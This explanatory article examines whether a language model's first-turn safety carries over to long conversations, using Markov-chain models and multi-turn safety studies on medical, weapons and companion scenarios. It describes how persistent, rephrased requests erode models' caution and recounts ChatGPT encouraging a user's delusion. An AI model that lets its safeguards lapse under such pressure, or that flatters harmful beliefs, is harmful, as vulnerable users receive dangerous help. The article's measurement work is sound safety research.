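# Whether a language model's initial caution still matters late in a long conversation

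## First replies, long conversations and the question between them

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, a small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer usefully and to decline or redirect requests that could lead to harm. Testers mostly check this caution by starting a new conversation with a risky request and looking at the reply. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and the share of safe replies in such a test is the model's first-turn safety.

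Users often continue well past that point. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts, which run to more than a million words. For nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. That case is extreme, but an evening's conversation about a bad week can easily reach fifty turns.

Suppose a user opens a conversation by asking how far they can exceed the prescribed dose of a sleeping pill. Over a hundred fresh conversations with each of two models, model A gives a safe reply 95 times and model B 80 times, so an ordinary safety test rates A as more cautious. Now suppose the user continues for fifty turns. They mention that they have taken the pills for years and that their doctor is on holiday, talk about work for a while, then return to the pills and ask again in other words. By turn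 fifty, the fifteen-point gap may have closed, lasted or grown. Or A may reach the same level as B, but twenty turns later. How much A's higher first-turn score matters in a long conversation depends on which of these happens.

### What the model reads at turn fifty

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text, and a conversation does not change them. If the model behaves differently in its fiftieth reply than in its first, the difference must come from the text it is continuing or from chance, since models usually pick their words with some randomness.

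That text is the conversation itself, which the model reads again before every reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the connection as "stateless", meaning that the programmer's software sends the full history each time. To get a fiftieth reply, it sends fifty user messages and the forty-nine replies so far. Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores the history on its own servers, but the model still depends on the transcript. A programmer can also insert a reply that Claude never gave as if it were Claude's, and Claude will carry on from there. Experimenters use this to build two conversations that are identical except for one earlier reply.

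A model's context is everything it reads before a reply, including any instructions from the developer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and notes that each reply becomes part of the later input, so by turn fifty much of what the model reads may be its own words. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but for some Claude models Anthropic removes that reasoning from earlier turns. At turn ten, such a model may see its refusal from turn two but not the reasoning that led to it.

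A context also has a maximum size. When a conversation outgrows it, a chat application may drop the oldest messages first or use compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace the older turns. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends compaction because the conversation has to fit and because "response quality degrades as a conversation grows", a remark about quality in general, not safety. Programmers can keep the most recent turns word for word, and can write their own summary instructions if the standard summary leaves out something a later turn needs. So at turn fifty the opening exchange may survive only as a line in a summary or be gone altogether, though truncation doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

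### How training produces caution, and on what material

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a network to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This gives it language and a great deal of knowledge, but no settled reluctance to explain dangerous things. They then train it in how to behave. In outline, people or other models write good replies to difficult messages or rate the model's own replies, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make replies like the good ones more probable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians supported its work on mental health, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating replies from different models.

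A model can reply safely without refusing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, answer supportively and point people to a crisis line. With GPT-5 it added "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as it can within safety limits, perhaps only a general answer rather than a detailed one. For the user with the sleeping pills, that might mean explaining why a higher dose is dangerous and suggesting they ring a pharmacist. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches them to reason about written safety guidelines before they answer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* reports that these models follow the guidelines more consistently and are harder to persuade to break them.

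All this training leaves behind a tendency, and it helps to write the tendency down. Let θ stand for the weights and *c* for a context. Then

P_θ(safe | *c*)

is the probability that the model's next reply is safe, given that context. The model's safety disposition is this whole function, with a value for every context that could arise. First-turn safety is its average over one very small class of contexts, those in which a single risky request stands alone. At turn *t* the context has become

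*c_t* = (*u*₁, *r*₁, *u*₂, *r*₂, …, *u_t*),

where the *u*'s are the user's messages and the *r*'s the model's replies. Nothing guarantees that a function with high values at *c*₁ also has high values at *c*₅₀. That depends on how far the training carries over to contexts of that kind.

Much of the training has not used long conversations. Salmani and Lewis (2026) write in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most safety procedures use short, single-prompt examples of harmful requests, with feedback on isolated replies. Most tests do the same, and those that cover several turns typically stop somewhere between three and ten. Short material is easier to write and label. The number of possible conversations also grows rapidly with length. Salmani and Lewis let both sides of a conversation branch in two at every message, and after eleven messages a single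 opening request had grown into 2,048 conversations, the most they could practically enumerate. At a hundred messages, no one can check more than a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, so developers have to rely on the model's judgement generalising.

### Simulated users and judge models

When researchers study behaviour over fifty turns in thousands of conversations, they usually use language models both to play the user and to judge the replies. The simulated user has instructions about its goal and how hard to push. A judge model then labels each of the assistant's replies as safe or unsafe. The safe-response rate at a given turn is the share of replies at that turn labelled safe. Plotting this rate from the first turn to the last gives the kind of curve needed to answer the question about A and B.

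The experiment by Salmani and Lewis is a clear example of the method. They tested three open-weight models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, on two harmful goals, one involving specialised medical advice and the other weapons construction. A second copy of the model under test played the user and kept pursuing the goal. Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for safe and unsafe text, labelled every reply. They ran 2,500 long conversations for each pairing of model and goal. (They count each message separately, so their "depth 101" means 51 replies, or 51 turns.) If those conversations were independent, the rate of unsafe replies at any one turn would have a standard error of at most about one percentage point. But all 2,500 start from the same opening message, so running more of them would not show how the model responds to a different request.

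The choice of simulated user matters a lot when comparing models. When each model talks to a copy of itself, changing the model changes both parties. If A does better than B at turn fifty, A may be the more cautious assistant or may have faced a less stubborn user. Salmani and Lewis say they did not set out to rank models, and their design would not support a ranking. A fairer comparison uses the same simulated user for every model, though the user's messages will still differ between conversations because they respond to what the assistant has written.

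Judge models make errors too. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI, so a judge model has no undisputed answer to match in this domain. A constant error would matter less here than one that grows with the conversation. Salmani and Lewis point out that a judge that reads the whole transcript may be influenced by forty turns of hostile talk when it labels the forty-first reply. Some of an apparent trend in the assistant's replies could then come from a change in how the judge labels them.

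Simulated users also may not talk as people do. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues object in *Beyond Simulations* (2026) that safety tests for mental health rely mainly on small simulated sets with an unknown relation to the language of real use. OpenAI reported in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that its new model did significantly worse than the previous one on self-harm when the user was simulated, but that trials with actual users showed no increase in undesirable replies. The company said it would investigate the discrepancy. Still, a great advantage of simulations is that a researcher can run the same situation a thousand times with a single thing changed.

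### OpenAI's statement of August 2025 and what followed

On 26 August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline at the first mention but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

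Taken literally, "degrade" is misleading, because the training is in the model's weights, which don't change during a conversation. But the training's effect on replies can weaken as the context becomes less like those in which the training took effect. OpenAI's statement gave no figures and concerned only its own product. It is good evidence that OpenAI had seen such failures, but it has no bearing on whether a more cautious model would have held out longer.

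OpenAI later announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, and by October 2025 it was moving such conversations to what it called safer models. A later reply in ChatGPT may therefore come from a different model than the first, which is one reason researchers prefer to test models outside the product. In a post that October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models maintained "over 95% reliability" on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce failures.

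OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40 to 60 safe responses in a hundred, or from 60 to 90. The 2025 statement was about a model that responds safely at first and later stops doing so, whereas the 2026 work was mostly about requests that look harmless on their own but become alarming given what the user wrote earlier, which requires the model to make more use of the transcript. For risks that emerge across separate conversations, OpenAI added short notes on earlier warning signs, which it keeps for a limited time. It still described recognising risk that emerges gradually as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

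The most recent of these claims come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). It describes the model as significantly harder than its predecessor to manipulate into giving harmful help, "including across longer trajectories", and reports better scores with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Those scores are the share of all the assistant's messages, early and late, that comply with policy. A score of 90% over fifty turns could mean five lapses scattered through the conversation or five in a row at the end, so a better score does not show whether the model improved early or late in the conversation.

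### Two meanings of "initial"

"Initial caution" can refer to two things, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about long conversations. It can mean the first reply, *r*₁, in which the model declined in one particular conversation. It can also mean the model's disposition to be cautious, which belongs to θ, exists before the conversation begins and affects every turn.

Two artificial models show that the effect of a first reply on later replies can differ greatly from the effect of trained caution. The first model ignores the conversation and gives a safe reply with probability 0.95 at each turn. Its first reply has no influence on its fiftieth, but its trained caution matters as much at turn fifty as at turn one. The second model gives a safe first reply with probability 0.95 and then repeats whatever it did first, so its trained caution affects later replies only through the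 first one.

Both models have a safe-response rate of 95% at every turn. If each is plotted alongside a less cautious version that starts at 80%, both plots show two flat lines fifteen points apart. But the two models are very different for users. With the forgetful model, 92% of fifty-turn conversations contain at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). With the repeating model, only 5% do, but every reply in those conversations is unsafe.

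Real models lie somewhere between the two, and average rates alone don't show where. Researchers can find out by planting first replies. To test whether the first reply still affects a conversation at turn fifty, a researcher takes one model, plants a refusal at the first turn of half the conversations and a compliant answer in the other half, and compares the halves at turn fifty. To test whether trained caution still matters by then, the researcher plants the same first reply in A and B and has the same simulated user talk to both. If A is still safer at turn fifty, the first reply cannot be the reason, because it was the same for both.

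## What a common endpoint would mean

Suppose two models with very different first-turn scores give equally few safe replies at turn fifty. The models may have become permanently alike, their curves may only be crossing at that point, or both scores may be too low for a difference to show. Simple mathematics helps to distinguish these possibilities and to separate the influence of the first reply from that of trained caution.

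### Attractors, basins and contraction

An attractor is a state, or a region of states, that a system moves toward from many starting points and then stays near. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* gives the example of a pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it began. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin. The word comes from rivers, where rain that falls anywhere in a river's basin ends up in the same lake. A landscape can have several lakes, and near the ridge between two basins, a very small push determines which lake a raindrop reaches.

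Mathematicians have used the word "attractor" in several ways. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared the definitions then in use and proposed a broad one. A randomly chosen starting point must have a positive chance of ending up at the attractor, and no smaller part of the attractor may draw in the same starting points. On this definition, every reasonably smooth system confined to a bounded space has at least one attractor. Saying that conversations "have an attractor" therefore means little without saying how many there are and which conversations end up at each.

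Contraction is a stronger property. A rule that takes a system from one state to the next is a contraction if it always shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed proportion, such as 15%. Such a rule can have only one resting point, because it would have to bring two resting points closer together while leaving each where it was. Every starting point therefore lies in the same basin, and the effect of where the system began shrinks with each step.

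### A model with two states

The simplest model of a conversation records only whether each reply is safe. Let *a* be the chance that an unsafe reply follows a safe one, and *b* the chance that a safe reply follows an unsafe one. Both stay the same throughout, and the chance that the next reply is safe depends only on whether the latest one was. This is a two-state Markov chain.

Let *s_t* be the safe-response rate at turn *t*. The safe replies at the next turn come partly from conversations that were safe and stayed so, and partly from conversations that recovered:

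*s_{t+1}* = (1 − *a*)*s_t* + *b*(1 − *s_t*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s_t*

The rate stops changing when as many conversations leave the safe state as return to it, which means *as* = *b*(1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives the long-run safe rate:

*s*\* = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

Now take two groups of conversations that follow this rule from different starting rates, *s* and *s′*. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the lone *b* and leaves

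*s_{t+1}* − *s′_{t+1}* = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*s_t* − *s′_t*)

Each turn therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − *a* − *b*. Unless *a* and *b* are both 0 or both 1, this factor is strictly between −1 and 1, so the rule is a contraction. The forgetful model described earlier, which is safe 95% of the time whatever came before, has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.95. Its factor is 0, so its first reply does not affect even its second. The model that always repeats its first reply has *a* = *b* = 0, so its factor is 1 and the gap stays the same.

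The rate across many conversations settles down, but any single conversation keeps switching between safe and unsafe replies. Safe runs last 1/*a* turns on average, and unsafe runs last 1/*b*.

This model is crude, but He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) found in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* that it predicted a related behaviour quite well. They recorded whether language models answered multiple-choice questions correctly, and then replied nine times with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". They estimated the two switching probabilities on 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. For maths problems followed by "Think again", the prediction for turn ten was off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

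Long-run accuracy was usually lower than first-turn accuracy, but the formula also allows it to rise. On a very hard exam, GPT-4.1-nano began with about 10% correct, and its accuracy rose by roughly two points. The values of *a* and *b* depend on what the user says as well as on the model. When He and colleagues reworded the maths question at each turn, the estimated long-run loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 13 points with "Think again" and 35 with "You are wrong".

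### Three cases

The table compares two invented models, a cautious one that responds safely on the first turn 95% of the time and a laxer one that does so 70% of the time. It gives their safe-response rates in per cent, with the cautious model first, under three assumptions about what happens after the first turn.

| Assumption | Turn 1 | Turn 11 | Turn 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.05 | 95 / 70 | 45 / 41 | 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 |
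| Cautious model has *a* = 0.02, laxer model 0.10; both have *b* = 0.05 | 95 / 70 | 83 / 41 | 72 / 33 | 71 / 33 |
| Cautious model has *a* = 0.02, laxer model 0.10; neither recovers (*b* = 0) | 95 / 70 | 78 / 24 | 35 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |

If both models have the same *a* and *b*, the gap shrinks by 15% each turn. After ten further turns it has fallen from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.05, and both models approach 0.33. In this case, training has made one model more careful with an opening request and changed nothing else. A first-turn test measures a real difference between the models, but that difference has nearly disappeared after a dozen turns.

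If the cautious model also slips less often later on, with *a* = 0.02, its long-run rate is 0.05/0.07, or 0.71. The laxer model still goes to 0.33, so the gap grows. The laxer model falls faster at first, so the gap peaks at 0.43 around turn fifteen and then settles at 0.38. A test that stopped at turn fifteen would slightly overstate the lasting difference.

If neither model ever recovers from an unsafe reply, the share of conversations that are still safe eventually falls to zero for both. Starting from a safe first reply, the first unsafe reply comes after 50 further turns on average in the cautious model and after 10 in the laxer one. Caution then only delays unsafe replies, but that may be enough for a user whose conversation ends first. At turn twenty, the cautious model is still safe in 65% of conversations and the laxer one in 9%, a difference that should matter to someone choosing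 between them even though both eventually reach zero.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools over many steps. It sorts an agent's condition into five levels, from safe to violated, and estimates the chances of moving between them from 285 recorded runs. A safe agent had a 54% chance of staying safe at the next step, and none of the agents that reached the violated level ever left it. This is partly because the levels record things like exposed data, which an agent can't take back. Similarly, when a researcher counts conversations with at least one unsafe reply, no conversation can leave that group. That makes *b* 0 by definition, and any two models that keep some minimum chance of failing at each turn will reach the same endpoint if the test runs long enough. Such a common endpoint comes from the counting rule and reveals very little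 about the models.

### A forgotten first reply and a lasting disposition

In the earlier case, both models can recover but the cautious one slips less often. Suppose a researcher plants the first reply in each conversation, using refusals in half of each model's conversations and compliant answers in the other half. By turn fifty, the planted reply makes a difference of 0.93⁴⁹, about three percentage points, in the cautious model and less than a tenth of a point in the laxer one. Yet the two models are 37 points apart. Since both started from the same mix of replies, and those replies now have almost no effect, the gap comes from the difference in trained caution.

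First-turn scores could even rank the two models in the wrong order. If the cautious model had a first-turn rate of 0.70 and the laxer one 0.95, with *a* and *b* unchanged, the cautious model would be ahead by turn five, and the rates at turn fifty would still be about 71% and 33%.

This is possible because the speed of forgetting depends on the sum of *a* and *b*, while the endpoint depends on their ratio. Doubling both makes a conversation forget its first replies faster without moving the endpoint. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that real models behave like this. Its equation for drift has a starting difference that fades and an endpoint that varies from model to model. Concluding that initial caution stops mattering because conversations forget their first replies therefore requires assuming that *a* and *b* are the same in both models. That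 may be true of some pairs of models, but only measurements can establish it.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove a much more general theorem in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. They treat the entire text in a model's context as the state of one very large Markov chain. When the context is full, each new token (a small piece of text) pushes out the oldest. They show that such a chain has a single long-run distribution, whatever the prompt. This result also doesn't show that every conversation must end up in the same place, because it applies to one model writing on its own, with no user to interrupt. Another model will in general have a different distribution.

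The theorem also doesn't guarantee that forgetting happens soon enough to matter. Zekri and colleagues give an upper limit on how much influence the prompt can still have, but this limit rules nothing out until the model has written twice as much text as its context can hold. Most conversations end long before that. Even in a toy model with two symbols and a context of three, the chain took about 300 steps to settle at an ordinary level of randomness, and at a much lower level it had not settled after a million.

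### Where the simple model fails

The two-state model predicts each reply from the previous one alone, whereas a language model reads the whole transcript. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) found that replies two and three turns back still had some influence beyond that of the latest one.

Salmani and Lewis report a pattern that also suggests the conversation's history influences replies. In their long adversarial conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became safer over time, but the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. If each reply depended only on the previous message, the assistant should have recovered. They caution that a message their classifier labels safe can still pursue a harmful goal in indirect words. The pattern is also compatible with the two-state model, where an unsafe reply makes another more likely whatever the user writes.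 It is evidence against a model with no memory, but it can't establish how far back the memory goes.

Users also react to the model's responses, so *a* and *b* may not stay constant. A user who gets a partial answer about the sleeping pills may ask for the rest, while one who gets a refusal may rephrase the question or leave. If users tend to leave after a refusal, the real transcripts that reach turn fifty will disproportionately be those in which the model had been complying, and the late safe-response rate will be lower than if everyone had stayed.

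For the question of initial caution, the most serious problem is that a conversation may have more than one stable state. For example, a model might follow the majority of its own earlier replies. If most were safe, the next is safe with probability 0.9. If most were unsafe, that probability is 0.1, and after a tie it is 0.5. The model can recover at any turn, but in most conversations early luck permanently decides whether the majority of replies are safe or unsafe.

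After a safe first reply, safe replies lead by one. Unsafe replies have a 1/9 chance of ever catching up, and if they do, the conversation is again equally likely to end up in the mostly safe or the mostly unsafe state. So a conversation that opens safely ends up in the mostly safe state with probability 8/9 + 1/18, or 94%, while one that opens unsafely has a 6% chance of ending up there. If the two invented models both follow this rule and differ only in their first replies, then in the long run 90% of the cautious model's conversations are in the mostly safe state, compared with 68% of the laxer model's. Their safe-response rates stay 18 points apart indefinitely.

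*Explicit estimates in the Bramson-Kalikow model* (Gallesco, Gallo and Takahashi, 2013) examines a process that generates an endless string of pluses and minuses. At each step, the process picks at random how many past symbols to look at and usually copies the more common one. Neither symbol ever has probability 0 or 1, but for some settings the same rule allows more than one long-run behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, the process fails to copy a quarter of the time, the shortest look back covers 217 symbols, and the next covers at least 577²¹⁷. No conversation is that long. The result proves that a process can keep depending on how it started even when every step involves some randomness, but it is not evidence that language models work this way.

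The abruptness of a majority rule matters. Fifty-one safe replies out of 100 have the same effect as 99, so a tiny imbalance can have large consequences much later. *Uniqueness vs. non-uniqueness in complete connections with modified majority rules* (Dias and Friedli, 2013) studies a related family of processes and finds that only one long-run behaviour remains when a smooth response replaces the sudden jump at an even split.

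Something similar happens in the invented example if the chance of a safe reply rises linearly with the share of earlier replies that were safe, from 0.1 when none were to 0.9 when all were. Every conversation then approaches a safe rate of one half, but extremely slowly, because each new reply is a smaller part of a longer transcript. At turn 51, the chance of a safe reply still differs by 39 percentage points depending on whether the first reply was safe. In a fifty-turn test, an effect of the first reply that eventually fades could easily look permanent.

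### Three tests to apply to data

With any set of measurements, researchers can check whether the differences between models shrink during a conversation, whether the models keep the same ranking, and whether the first reply predicts the last across conversations with a single model.

Most people would first look for a narrowing spread between models, and the study of repeated questioning by He and colleagues gives an example. On maths problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash began about ten points ahead of GPT-4.1-nano, and the average long-run losses estimated in the study would shrink that lead to between four and five points. This is partial convergence in accuracy, not safety. A spread can widen and then close only because both models are near zero and can't go lower, so it helps to look at the whole curve. Chance also matters more in the middle of the scale. With a hundred conversations per model,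 two models with a true safe rate of 50% will differ by seven points or more about a third of the time. At 95%, they will differ by about three points or more just as often.

In the two-state model with *a* + *b* below 1, two language models that share the same *a* and *b* keep their order as the gap between them shrinks. So if two models' curves cross by more than chance would explain, the models must differ in how they behave after the first turn. The first-turn ranking is then a poor guide to long conversations, but the crossing is evidence that dispositions still matter in them. An order that survives is harder to interpret, because the gap may have lasted or almost closed.

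Neither comparison between models shows whether the first reply affects later ones. To test that, a researcher has to compare late replies from the same model in conversations that opened safely and unsafely. In the two-state model, the difference in safe rates at turn *t* is (1 − *a* − *b*)^(*t*−1), so it should shrink by the same proportion at each turn. A difference that shrinks by a smaller proportion each turn suggests that the older transcript matters too, and one that levels off above zero suggests several stable states. The request has to be the same throughout. Otherwise, a dangerous but innocent-looking request may get unsafe replies at both ends of the conversation, and the first reply will seem to have caused the last. Even with a fixed request, a model with a first-turn safe rate of 99% gives only one unsafe opening in a hundred, so the researcher will often have to insert an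 unsafe first reply.

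## Measured safety from the first turn to the last

Salmani and Lewis's measurements are the closest available to the case of models A and B, because they extend to the fifty-first reply. Shorter studies are more useful for comparing one model with another.

### Fifty-one replies under constant pressure

Salmani and Lewis tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. The simulated user was persistent but used none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's training, such as coded text or role-play.

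In the first of two experiments, they built ten complete trees of conversations for each pairing of model and goal, up to the sixth reply (depth 11 in their count). In the second, they followed individual conversations to the fifty-first reply (depth 101). The table shows the percentage of responses that were safe.

| Goal | Model | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | GPT-OSS-20B | 90 | 46 | 28 |
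| Medical advice | Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Medical advice | Gemma-4-26B | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Weapons | GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Weapons | Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Weapons | Gemma-4-26B | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Averaged over the six rows, the rate fell by 47 points between the first reply and the sixth, and by another 19 over the next forty-five replies. Most of the loss came early, but Salmani and Lewis describe a further decline near the end of the long conversations, so the rate may not have levelled off by the fifty-first reply.

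The gap between models shows no clear trend. For medical advice, the best and worst models were 15 points apart at the first reply, 8 at the sixth and 13 at the fifty-first. For weapons, all three models started at 100%, and the best and worst were 9 points apart at the sixth reply and 8 at the fifty-first. If the models had shared the same chances of slipping and recovering, a 15-point gap should have almost vanished after fifty replies.

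For medical advice, Llama started ahead of GPT-OSS but was behind it by the sixth reply. For both goals, the models were in the same order at the fifty-first reply as at the sixth. Llama's initial lead may have been due to chance, however. Each tree begins with two candidate replies, so the first-turn rates from ten trees rest on twenty replies. Llama led GPT-OSS by two replies and Gemma by three. The long experiment's table gives identical first-turn rates, which suggests that they come from the same twenty replies.

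Each figure in the last column, by contrast, is based on 2,500 conversations, so gaps of 8 to 13 points are unlikely to be due to chance. But because each model was talking to a copy of itself, Gemma's low rates could also mean that it plays a more persuasive user.

The study used only two opening requests, so it is also hard to say how typical these levels are. At the fifty-first reply, the average safe-response rate was 22% for medical advice and 39% for weapons. That 17-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst model on either goal. Salmani and Lewis did not have people or other classifiers check Llama Guard's labels, and left that to future work.

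The experiment also does not isolate the effect of length. As a conversation goes on, the number of turns, the pressure from the user and the model's earlier concessions increase together. Salmani and Lewis therefore describe their result as a loss of safety under sustained persistence and do not attribute it to the number of turns alone.

### Eight models and one fixed user

In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) scripted the user's side of 500 three-turn medical conversations so that every model received the same messages. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they intend to treat it themselves, and asks for help with medication. In the two follow-up messages, the user keeps to this plan and rephrases the request, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe or what to request at a pharmacy. A language model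 drafted the scripts, two physicians reviewed all of them, and Jamil and Schmitt finalized the wording before testing any model.

Eight models were each run on all 500 scripts, for a total of 4,000 conversations. The user's messages in a script were the same for every model, but each model's context also included its own earlier replies. GPT-4o then labelled the replies. A reply was unsafe if it moved the user's plan forward, for example by confirming a drug or giving a dose, even if it also contained a warning. A middle label, "leaky", covered replies that disclosed relevant drug information without recommending anything.

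The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies at each turn. It also gives the any-turn failure rate, which is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, and the collapse rate, which is the share of conversations with a safe first reply that later contained an unsafe one.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Any turn | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 | 35.6 | 24.4 |
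| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2 | 40.4 | 21.4 | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 86.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 90.6 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| All models | 26.4 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 61.4 |

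Of the 1,789 conversations that collapsed, 1,565 did so at the second turn. Between the second and third turns, the unsafe rate fell slightly in seven of the eight models and stayed the same in the other. So a safe opening often lasted only one reply, but there was no steady decline like the one Salmani and Lewis found with a user who adapts.

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 40 points at turn one to 65 at turn two and 74 at turn three. Llama 4 Maverick accounts for much of the first gap, since the other seven models all started between 14.8% and 33.8%. The standard deviation across models, which depends less on a single outlier, also rose, from 12 to 21 to 26 points.

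Rates near the bottom of the scale have little room to differ, so some of the widening between models might come simply from their rates moving toward the middle. Comparing odds is a way to check this, and the gap still grew. The odds of an unsafe reply were seven times as high for the worst model as for the best at turn one, and 47 times as high at turn three.

Their order changed only moderately. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Between the unsafe rates at turn one and turn three it is 0.88. The four safest models kept their places, and all the reshuffling happened among the other four. The order at turn two was exactly the order at turn three, which resembles the early settling in the results of Salmani and Lewis. (Jamil and Schmitt report a correlation of 0.81, but they compare first-turn unsafe rates with collapse rates.)

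Even so, a model's first-turn score is a poor guide to how much its safety will decline. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave 20.0% and 20.4% unsafe replies at turn one, but by turn three they were 21 points apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro started 8 points better than GPT-5.4 Mini and finished 27 points worse.

### Safe openings with different endings

Jamil and Schmitt also count how often each sequence of three labels occurs for each model. We can use these counts to check whether the models differed at turn three only because some had more conversations that started badly.

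Among conversations with a safe first reply, 10% of Grok's third replies were unsafe, compared with 83% of Gemini's. The two models opened safely on somewhat different sets of scripts, but at least 287 scripts must be in both sets. Even in the worst case for this comparison, Gemini's rate on the shared scripts would be at least 78% and Grok's at most 14%. Jamil and Schmitt note that safe first replies can still be worded differently, and that giving every model the same first reply would be a cleaner test. Still, a gap this large is good evidence that the models' dispositions continued to matter after the first turn.

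The models differed in how easily they slipped into unsafe replies and how easily they recovered. After a safe first reply, the second was unsafe in 22% of Grok's conversations and 89% of Gemini's. After an unsafe second reply, the third was safe in 52% of Grok's conversations, 9% of Gemini's and 4% of Llama 4 Maverick's. These eight models therefore don't fit the version of the two-state model in which all models share the same *a* and *b* and so drift to the same level. Three turns with changing questions are far too few to estimate how often any of them would reply unsafely at turn fifty.

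Within each model, conversations with an unsafe first reply were more likely to have an unsafe third reply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the third reply was unsafe 66% of the time after an unsafe first reply and 27% of the time after a safe one. This doesn't necessarily mean that the first reply influenced the third, because some medical conditions drew more unsafe replies from the start. For example, 42% of first replies about urinary and kidney infections were unsafe, compared with 9% of those about fever in infants.

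The wording of the follow-up also made a large difference. After a safe first reply, the second was unsafe 22% of the time if the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy, and 80% of the time if the user framed the question as a comparison with other people. That range is nearly as large as the range between models.

GPT-4o's labels seem reliable enough to support these comparisons. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations without knowing which model had written the replies, and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o matched their final labels for 96% of first replies and 93% of second and third replies, so its accuracy fell only slightly as the conversation grew. It tended to miss unsafe replies. The physicians found at least one in 70.5% of these conversations, and GPT-4o found at least one in 66.0%.

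The exact percentages depend on the test conditions. Jamil and Schmitt switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could and used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer usually supplies. An earlier round with less uniform settings gave noticeably different rates for some models, especially Grok. Grok has the lowest rates at every turn, but the gap still grows without it, from 39 points at turn one to 65 at turn three.

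### Results for newer models

The models in *TAF-MED* date from before the summer of 2026. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Each model played a companion, such as a friend or romantic partner. Gemini 3.8 Flash always simulated the user, with instructions to press for one kind of harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or control of the user. The tested model was told its character but not the purpose of the conversation.

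Liao and colleagues prepared 1,300 situations and ran each as four separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each conversation as a whole. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, compared with 19.7% of those with three turns, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven.

The newest models did much better than the average. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 1.2% at one turn to 5.4% at seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash from 3.5% to 8.1%, and GLM 5.3 Flash from 3.7% to 9.6%. All three hardly changed between five turns and seven. But a good first-turn score did not guarantee a good later one. MiniMax-M3 rose from 2.6% to 18.5%, while MiMo V2.6 Pro rose from 2.7% to 9.9%.

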